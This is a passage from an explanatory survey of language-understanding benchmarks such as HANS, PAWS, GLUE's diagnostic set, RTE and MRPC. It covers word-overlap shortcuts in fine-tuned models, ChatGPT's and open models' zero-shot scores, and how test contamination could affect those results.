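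McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each shortcut, five in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, producing 30,000 sentence pairs in all. The researchers chose words so that any noun could plausibly go with any verb, because otherwise a model could reject "the book read the student" as implausible without using the premise.

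After fine-tuning on MNLI, the smaller BERT reached 84% accuracy on that task. On HANS, it labelled almost every pair as entailment, and its accuracy averaged about 55% across the six parts, where guessing gives 50%. It was wrong every time the two people in a sentence changed places, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators".

This failure comes more from the training data than from the network. In MNLI's training set, 2,158 pairs support the overlap shortcut and 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a "not" in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, and a model can handle them with a separate rule about negation. Earlier research had found that BERT can tell subjects from objects, but few MNLI training pairs require that ability.

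When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score stayed about the same. But much of what it learned was specific to the templates that generated the pairs. In one experiment, they left out the templates in which the premise opens with a subordinate clause, such as "Unless the senators ran" or "Because the banker ran", and the hypothesis repeats that clause. BERT then rejected almost all of these hypotheses, so it was right on 100% of the "unless" type, where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, but only 3% of the "because" type, where it does.

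HANS is also harder than MNLI for crowdworkers, who got 76% right on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in the earlier GLUE study. Three linguists got 97% on HANS. The crowdworkers were about as accurate on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first (75%) as on pairs where it does not (77%), so they were not using the shortcut. BERT made nearly all its errors on pairs where the second sentence does not follow.

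RTE models make the same kind of error in a milder form. Pham and colleagues report that, on unshuffled development pairs, RoBERTa recognized 127 of 145 hypotheses that follow from the premise, but only 72 of 131 that do not. Of its 77 mistakes, 59 were accepting a hypothesis it should have rejected. A model that relies on overlap between premise and hypothesis would be expected to make such mistakes on this dataset, where a dropped phrase or a changed verb often decides the label. However, the counts do not show how much the rejected hypotheses overlapped with their premises, so other tendencies could also produce this pattern.

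Fine-tuned models still had this bias in 2025. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the HANS examples. Only half of HANS has that label, so their accuracy cannot have been much above 55%, the same as BERT's in 2019. Adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning to the text pushed the models toward "non-entailment" but did not improve their results. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) uses HANS to look for the same bias in a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on MNLI. Both studies concern models fine-tuned on MNLI, whereas a large model that answers from instructions alone has not been fine-tuned on MNLI's lopsided examples.

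### Paraphrases with the same words in another order

Paraphrase datasets have a similar gap, since they contain few pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". In the Quora question pairs (QQP), about 1,000 pairs have the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are duplicates, so a model trained on them can learn to treat questions with the same words as having the same meaning.

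Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, made 108,463 pairs with very high word overlap, in two ways:

- A program swapped words or names of the same type within a sentence, and a language model kept the results that read naturally. "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Most of these pairs are not paraphrases.
- For Wikipedia sentences, a second program translated the sentence into German and back, and kept versions that had nearly the same words, often in a different order. About 95% of these pairs are paraphrases.

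Annotators corrected or rejected clumsy sentences from the swapping program. Five people judged each pair, and Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments only on pairs where at least four agreed.

The smaller BERT, fine-tuned on QQP, scored 90.5% on QQP's own test but 33.5% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Paraphrases make up 31.3% of the whole Quora portion, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would have done almost as well. After training on about 12,000 PAWS pairs as well, BERT scored 85.0% on PAWS, and its QQP score did not change. With the same extra pairs, a simple model that ignores word order went from 29.0% to 30.0%.

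On the Wikipedia portion, BERT scored 90.4% after training on the labelled pairs, and 91.9% when it trained beforehand on a larger set that the programs had labelled automatically. SuperGLUE's crowdworkers reached 84% on this portion, but the people who labelled PAWS agreed with the majority label 94.7% of the time, so the crowdworkers' low score probably reflects brief instructions more than ambiguity in the pairs.

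Part of the high scores on QQP therefore comes from word overlap, a cue that fails on pairs built to break it. The case is less simple for MRPC, whose filters admitted a pair only if the sentences differed by at least eight words. This excluded pairs with the same words in a different order, so a model can ignore who did what to whom and lose little accuracy, which explains why it hardly reacts when two nouns are swapped. The filters also made word overlap a weaker cue, since the pairs that are not paraphrases share many words too. The remaining difficulty is judging whether an extra fact in one sentence matters, which neither word order nor word matching settles.

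### The diagnostic set

GLUE's diagnostic set belongs with these tests because the two sentences in each pair share most of their words, whichever label is correct. The best overall model score on the set rose from 28 in 2018 to 42 by mid-2019. Language researchers scored 80, and guessing would score 0.

Wang and colleagues broke the 2018 results down by phenomenon. Some of the examples below are invented for illustration.

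| Phenomenon | Example of what a model must get right | Best baseline overall | Highest score by any 2018 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal quantifiers | Sympathy for "all those affected" includes sympathy for one victim | 85 | 85 |
| Double negation | "Never seen a hummingbird not flying" is weaker than "never seen a hummingbird" | 42 | 42 |
| Pronoun reference | Who "she" is | 33 | 40 |
| Negation inside a word | "Agree" against "disagree" | 20 | 60 |
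| Downward monotonicity | "No pets came" entails "no dogs came", not the reverse | −3 | 12 |
| Restrictivity | "The pilots who drank" are only some of the pilots; "the pilots, who drank," are all of them | −26 | 9 |

These scores can't be used to rank the phenomena by difficulty, but a score at or below zero is still a failure. The score of 85 is less impressive than it looks because, as Wang and colleagues found, the word "all" was often enough to get the answer.

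The errors on downward monotonicity have a clear pattern. Making a sentence vaguer usually keeps it true, so "a dog came" entails "an animal came". Negation reverses this. In one diagnostic pair, the timing of a meeting "has not been set" in one sentence and "has not been considered" in the other. The second sentence entails the first, but the first doesn't entail the second, because people may have discussed the timing without setting it. The models detected such substitutions but predicted entailment in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues connect this to the overlap shortcut that HANS tests.

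According to the SuperGLUE paper by Wang and colleagues, systems had improved on double negation by mid-2019, but restrictivity remained hard, and scores on sentences with "or" and downward monotonicity were still below chance. BERT also did poorly on "or" sentences in HANS, where it rejected only 1% of the hypotheses that restate one half of the sentence.

SuperGLUE merged the diagnostic set's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into one, so that models trained on RTE could be tested on it directly. BERT trained on RTE alone scored 23 on the diagnostic set. With MNLI training first it scored 38, and crowdworkers scored 77. With the same MNLI training, BERT scored 79% on RTE. A model can thus answer four in five RTE pairs correctly while handling negation, "or" and scope badly, presumably because most RTE pairs do not depend on them.

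## Tests of large language models without task training

A fine-tuned model learns from its training examples both how to do the task and the habits of the people who labelled them. Large language models can attempt a task from written instructions alone, which helps to separate the two. In early 2023, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT got 88% of a small RTE sample right this way, but only 66% of an MRPC sample. BERT, a smaller model fine-tuned on each task, got 70% on RTE and 90% on MRPC when tested on the same examples.

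### Prompts in place of training examples

A prompt is the text that a person gives a language model. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and the test item, and a few-shot prompt also contains a few solved examples. Neither method changes the model's weights. In chain-of-thought prompting, the researcher also asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

Fine-tuning uses far more labelled examples for SST-2 than for RTE, but zero-shot prompting uses none for either. If RTE is hard for BERT mostly because its training set is small, a prompted model should do about as well on RTE as on MNLI, an entailment task with a much larger training set. A task whose labels follow an unstated convention should become harder without thousands of examples to learn it from.

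Prompting also adds the difficulty of turning the model's reply into a label. Some researchers read the reply and mark it wrong if it is not one of the allowed labels. Others compare the probabilities the model gives to the label words and choose the most probable one, so there is always an answer.

### ChatGPT on GLUE in early 2023

In the fullest comparison, *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2023) tested the 31 January 2023 version of ChatGPT on every GLUE task except WNLI. Because their use of ChatGPT was limited, they drew only 25 development examples per label, or 50 for a task with two labels and 75 for MNLI. They had ChatGPT suggest five prompts for each task, found that the choice made little difference on sentiment, and kept one. The RTE prompt contains the premise and the instruction to "determine if the following statement is entailed". The MRPC prompt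 contains the two sentences and the question "do these two sentences have the same semantics?"

BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on the full training sets and scored on the same samples. The few-shot prompts shown in the paper have one solved example for each label, so "five-shot" probably means five examples per label, or ten on a two-label task. The table gives accuracy.

| Task | BERT-base, fine-tuned | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | ChatGPT, zero-shot | ChatGPT, five-shot | ChatGPT, five-shot with reasoning |
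|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| RTE | 70.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| MNLI (first set) | 82.7 | 88.0 | 89.3 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| QNLI | 84.0 | 94.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| QQP | 80.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 86.0 |
| MRPC | 90.0 | 92.0 | 66.0 | 76.0 | 82.0 |

With 50 examples, one answer is worth two points, so most of the small differences in the table are not meaningful. ChatGPT's zero-shot scores on RTE and MRPC differ by 22 points, which is more than two and a half standard errors and unlikely to be due to chance. Each sample has equal numbers of every label, so guessing gets 50% on both tasks and the raw scores can be compared directly.

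ChatGPT's RTE result held up on all 277 development pairs, where it scored 83.8% zero-shot and 89.9% with five-shot reasoning, two to four points lower than on the small sample. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, used a different prompt and reported 85.9% on the same number of pairs, six more correct answers than the zero-shot result above. They also reported 93.7% on the 872 SST-2 examples but did not test MRPC.

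ChatGPT's zero-shot 83.8% is 232 correct pairs. BERT-large got 231 after training on MNLI and then on RTE.

RTE looked harder than MNLI largely because it had less training data, and ChatGPT's results roughly fit this explanation. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 100, fine-tuned BERT-large scored 40 points lower on RTE than on MNLI, and training it on only 500 examples of each halved that gap. ChatGPT averaged 85.3% on samples from MNLI's two development sets and 83.8% on RTE, which are 78 and 68 on this scale. That is a gap of about 10 points, although the MNLI sample had only 150 examples.

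More training data can still help on RTE. Qin and colleagues list published scores for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which got 72.9% zero-shot and 95.8% after fine-tuning, above the crowdworkers' 93.6%.

### Where the mistakes fall on RTE

On RTE, ChatGPT reports false entailments more often than it misses real ones. In Qin and colleagues' test, it correctly classified 92.5% of the hypotheses that follow from the premise but only 78.6% of those that do not, which amounts to 11 missed entailments and 28 false ones among 277 pairs. An older OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, text-davinci-003, missed entailments more often than it reported false ones, with about 43 missed and 12 false.

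Qin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ChatGPT learned to favour factual statements from human feedback, the stage of training in which people rate a model's replies. Whatever the cause, two models from the same company applied different standards for what "follows from" a text when they had no labelled examples showing RTE's standard. RTE's loose definition of entailment leaves room for such differences. The effect on accuracy was moderate, as both models still got at least 80% right.

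One of the inference failures that Zhong and colleagues print involves a pronoun. ChatGPT explained that Jane gave candy to Joan because Jane was hungry, but a hungry person would keep the candy. The sentence appears to be one of the original Winograd puzzles, although WNLI is not among the eight tasks they scored.

### The missing threshold in MRPC

On MRPC, ChatGPT and BERT-base each correctly identified 22 of the 25 equivalent pairs. ChatGPT also mislabeled 14 of the 25 non-equivalent pairs as equivalent, while BERT-base mislabeled two.

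In the real MRPC, about 68% of the pairs are paraphrases. With the same error rates, ChatGPT's accuracy would be 0.68 × 0.88 + 0.32 × 0.44, or about 74%, six points higher than calling every pair a paraphrase. Its F1 would be about 82, one point above that baseline. BERT-large also gets 74% accuracy on the real test set after training on 500 pairs.

MRPC's judges had no fixed rule for how much two sentences could differ and still count as paraphrases, so a prompted model has to guess their threshold. If this is ChatGPT's main problem, solved examples should help by bringing its threshold closer to theirs.

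Zhong and colleagues don't break down the few-shot results by label, but the numbers can be recovered from the accuracy and the F1. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors),

where TP is the number of equivalent pairs that the model recognized. For the one-shot prompt, the accuracy of 66% means 17 errors out of 50, and an F1 of 65.3 then requires TP to be 16. The same calculation gives the other rows.

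| Prompt | Equivalent pairs right (of 25) | Non-equivalent pairs right (of 25) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 22 | 11 | 66% |
| One-shot | 16 | 17 | 66% |
| Five-shot | 21 | 17 | 76% |
| Zero-shot with reasoning | 18 | 21 | 78% |
| Five-shot with reasoning | 20 | 21 | 82% |

Giving ChatGPT one solved example of each label made it much stricter. It rejected six more of the non-equivalent pairs and six more of the equivalent ones, so its accuracy stayed the same. It was no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, which means a misplaced threshold can't be the whole explanation.

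Adding only an instruction to answer step by step also raised ChatGPT's zero-shot score by 12 points. The instruction contains no information about the judges' habits, so most of the gain must come from comparing the sentences more carefully.

In both of the MRPC failures that Zhong and colleagues print, the two sentences report that a value rose or fell, but by different amounts. ChatGPT treated the shared direction as enough to call them paraphrases. A model can notice that the amounts differ without knowing MRPC's conventions.

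A model has to decide whether a difference in amounts means that two sentences are not paraphrases. The pair about Hartford's share price is labeled "equivalent" although its figures differ, probably because the judges never saw them. A model that always rejects pairs with different amounts gets that pair wrong, and one that ignores amounts gets Zhong and colleagues' two pairs wrong. A fine-tuned model can learn from the training set how often each label goes with this type of difference, but a prompted model has to use its own rule.

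The direction of the errors is further evidence that MRPC's labels follow a convention. The prompt asks whether the sentences have the same semantics, but the meanings in most of MRPC's equivalent pairs differ slightly, because one sentence usually has an extra fact. Someone who took the question literally would reject too many of these pairs. ChatGPT accepted too many pairs when it answered immediately, but when it reasoned step by step it rejected seven equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted four others. A literal reader would also be expected to wrongly reject more pairs than they wrongly accepted, although the counts are too small to settle the question.

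Of these prompts, five-shot reasoning worked best on MRPC. ChatGPT's error rates with it would give an accuracy of about 81% on MRPC's real mix of paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs, with a standard error of about six points. Crowdworkers scored 80.8%. On Zhong and colleagues' sample, the fine-tuned models still scored about ten points higher than ChatGPT. It may be that neither people nor a prompted model can do much better on MRPC without training on many of its labels.

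STS-B, the graded similarity task, also depends on a convention, since a model has to learn what a 2 or a 4 means on the scale. ChatGPT's zero-shot scores were least accurate for pairs that people had rated below 2.5, and its Pearson correlation was 80.9, against 83.0 for BERT-base. Five-shot prompting raised this to 89.0, so a few examples taught ChatGPT most of the scale. Prompting with examples helped less on MRPC, perhaps because a few examples can show how a scale works but not which of the many possible extra details matter.

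Few-shot results also depend on which examples go into the prompt. Zhong and colleagues tried five one-shot prompts on CoLA, the grammar task, and ChatGPT's scores varied, improving when the example resembled the test sentences. On MRPC they report one result for each kind of prompt, so different example pairs could have changed the few-shot rows of the table.

### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Newer zero-shot scores exist for models that anyone can download, mostly because researchers needed a baseline for another experiment. Belanec and colleagues tested Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 before fine-tuning it on any task. They named the two labels in each prompt, asked for only the label in reply, and reported F1 scores.

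| Task | Before training | After LoRA training |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.2 | 95.9 |
| MRPC | 78.8 | 91.0 |
| RTE | 69.7 | 85.7 |
| QQP | 0.5 | 88.2 |
| SuperGLUE's pronoun task | 43.6 | 53.6 |

SST-2 is again the only one of these tasks that Llama does well on without training. Its other scores in the middle column are close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer, so they could reflect some skill or hardly any. Labeling every MRPC pair equivalent would give an F1 of 81, and answering "entailment" to every RTE pair would give about 69.

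Llama's F1 score on QQP was 0.5. QQP and MRPC are nearly the same task, and Belanec and colleagues' instructions for them differ little except in the label words, "duplicate" for QQP and "equivalent" for MRPC. Llama must have given the positive label for almost none of the QQP duplicates, or given it in a form that the scoring program did not recognize. F1 gives no credit for correct "not duplicate" answers, so Llama's accuracy may have been far higher than this score suggests.

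Research on knowledge editing also provides scores. An editing method changes particular facts stored in a model's weights, such as which company developed a product, without retraining the model. Too many edits can damage the model's other abilities, so researchers run several GLUE tasks before and after editing. The scores from before editing are those of an ordinary prompted model.

In *ManiEdit* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had an accuracy of 81.2% on RTE and 82.8% on MNLI before editing. Those scores are 62% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy on RTE and 74% on MNLI. The 12-point gap between these percentages is close to ChatGPT's. With no labelled examples, Qwen2.5 scored about 11 points higher on RTE than BERT-large did after fine-tuning on that task.

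Accuracy after editing depends heavily on the scoring method. Two older editing methods reduced Qwen2.5's accuracy on RTE to 0.0% within 100 edits. Guessing would get about half of the pairs right, so the damaged model had presumably stopped producing either label, and its replies were all counted as wrong. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), the most damaging methods reduced Llama 3's accuracy on SST-2's film reviews from 96.5% to 50%, as one would expect if the scoring always assigns one of the two labels. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) does this for SST-2, MRPC, CoLA and RTE by comparing label probabilities.

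Scores from before editing can also be implausibly low. *SUIT* (2025) reports F1 for three open models on five GLUE-style tasks and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. One model averages 63 and the other two average below 30. Always giving the positive label would score far above 30 on most of these tasks. The two low averages therefore probably reflect replies in the wrong form, and ranking the tasks by them would be a mistake.

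Differences in method make it hard to combine results across these papers:

- *FABLE* (2026) draws five examples per task for each edit, too few for a reliable F1 on any one of those samples.
- *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) scores CoLA by F1 instead of the usual Matthews correlation, to put all its tasks on one scale.
- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, count MMLU as one of six GLUE tasks, so their "GLUE" average includes a test that is not in GLUE.

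These choices are reasonable for checking whether a model has got worse, since the same method applies before and after, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether RTE is harder than MRPC. The models are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge the flagship models of late 2026.

### Test items in the pretraining text

A prompted model may have already seen the test examples in training. GLUE's development sets are public, with their labels, and the ChatGPT studies and the open-model scores above rely on development examples or sets of the same size, so GLUE's secret test labels do not protect these results. For RTE and MRPC, the test labels are public too. Belanec and colleagues note that developers often use GLUE and SuperGLUE in pretraining large models and in later training to follow instructions. They included newer mathematics and programming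 tests partly for this reason.

Researchers have several ways of looking for contamination, as the presence of test items in training data is called:

- If the pretraining text is available, they can search it for long runs of words from the test, as others have done for the Winograd puzzles. A match shows that the model could have read the sentence, but the label may not have been beside it.
- If the text is secret, they can give the model the beginning of a test example and see whether it completes the rest word for word. A model that reproduces the second sentence of an MRPC pair has almost certainly seen it. A failure proves less, because a model can be influenced by text that it cannot recite.
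- They can write new examples in the same style and compare the scores. A large drop suggests memorization, provided that the new examples are no harder than the old ones.

Neither ChatGPT study reports such a check, but the models' errors give some indirect evidence. If ChatGPT had memorized MRPC's labels, it would probably not have accepted 14 of 25 non-equivalent pairs as paraphrases, and seeing one solved example would not have reversed its tendency to accept pairs. On RTE, two OpenAI models made mostly opposite mistakes, which is hard to explain if both were recalling the same answers. Wholesale memorization is therefore unlikely, but ChatGPT may still have seen some of the RTE pairs, which could have raised its score by a few points.

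Indirect exposure matters more for comparing RTE with MRPC. MNLI and SNLI together contain almost a million public labelled entailment pairs, which developers can easily convert into prompts for instruction training. A model trained on them has been trained extensively on RTE's question without seeing any of its examples. Fine-tuning on MNLI raised BERT's RTE score by more than ten points, so similar training could account for part of ChatGPT's success. MRPC has no such substitute, since training on QQP first did not help BERT on it. A model tested "zero-shot" may therefore have seen many thousands of examples very close to RTE's but none that follow MRPC's convention.
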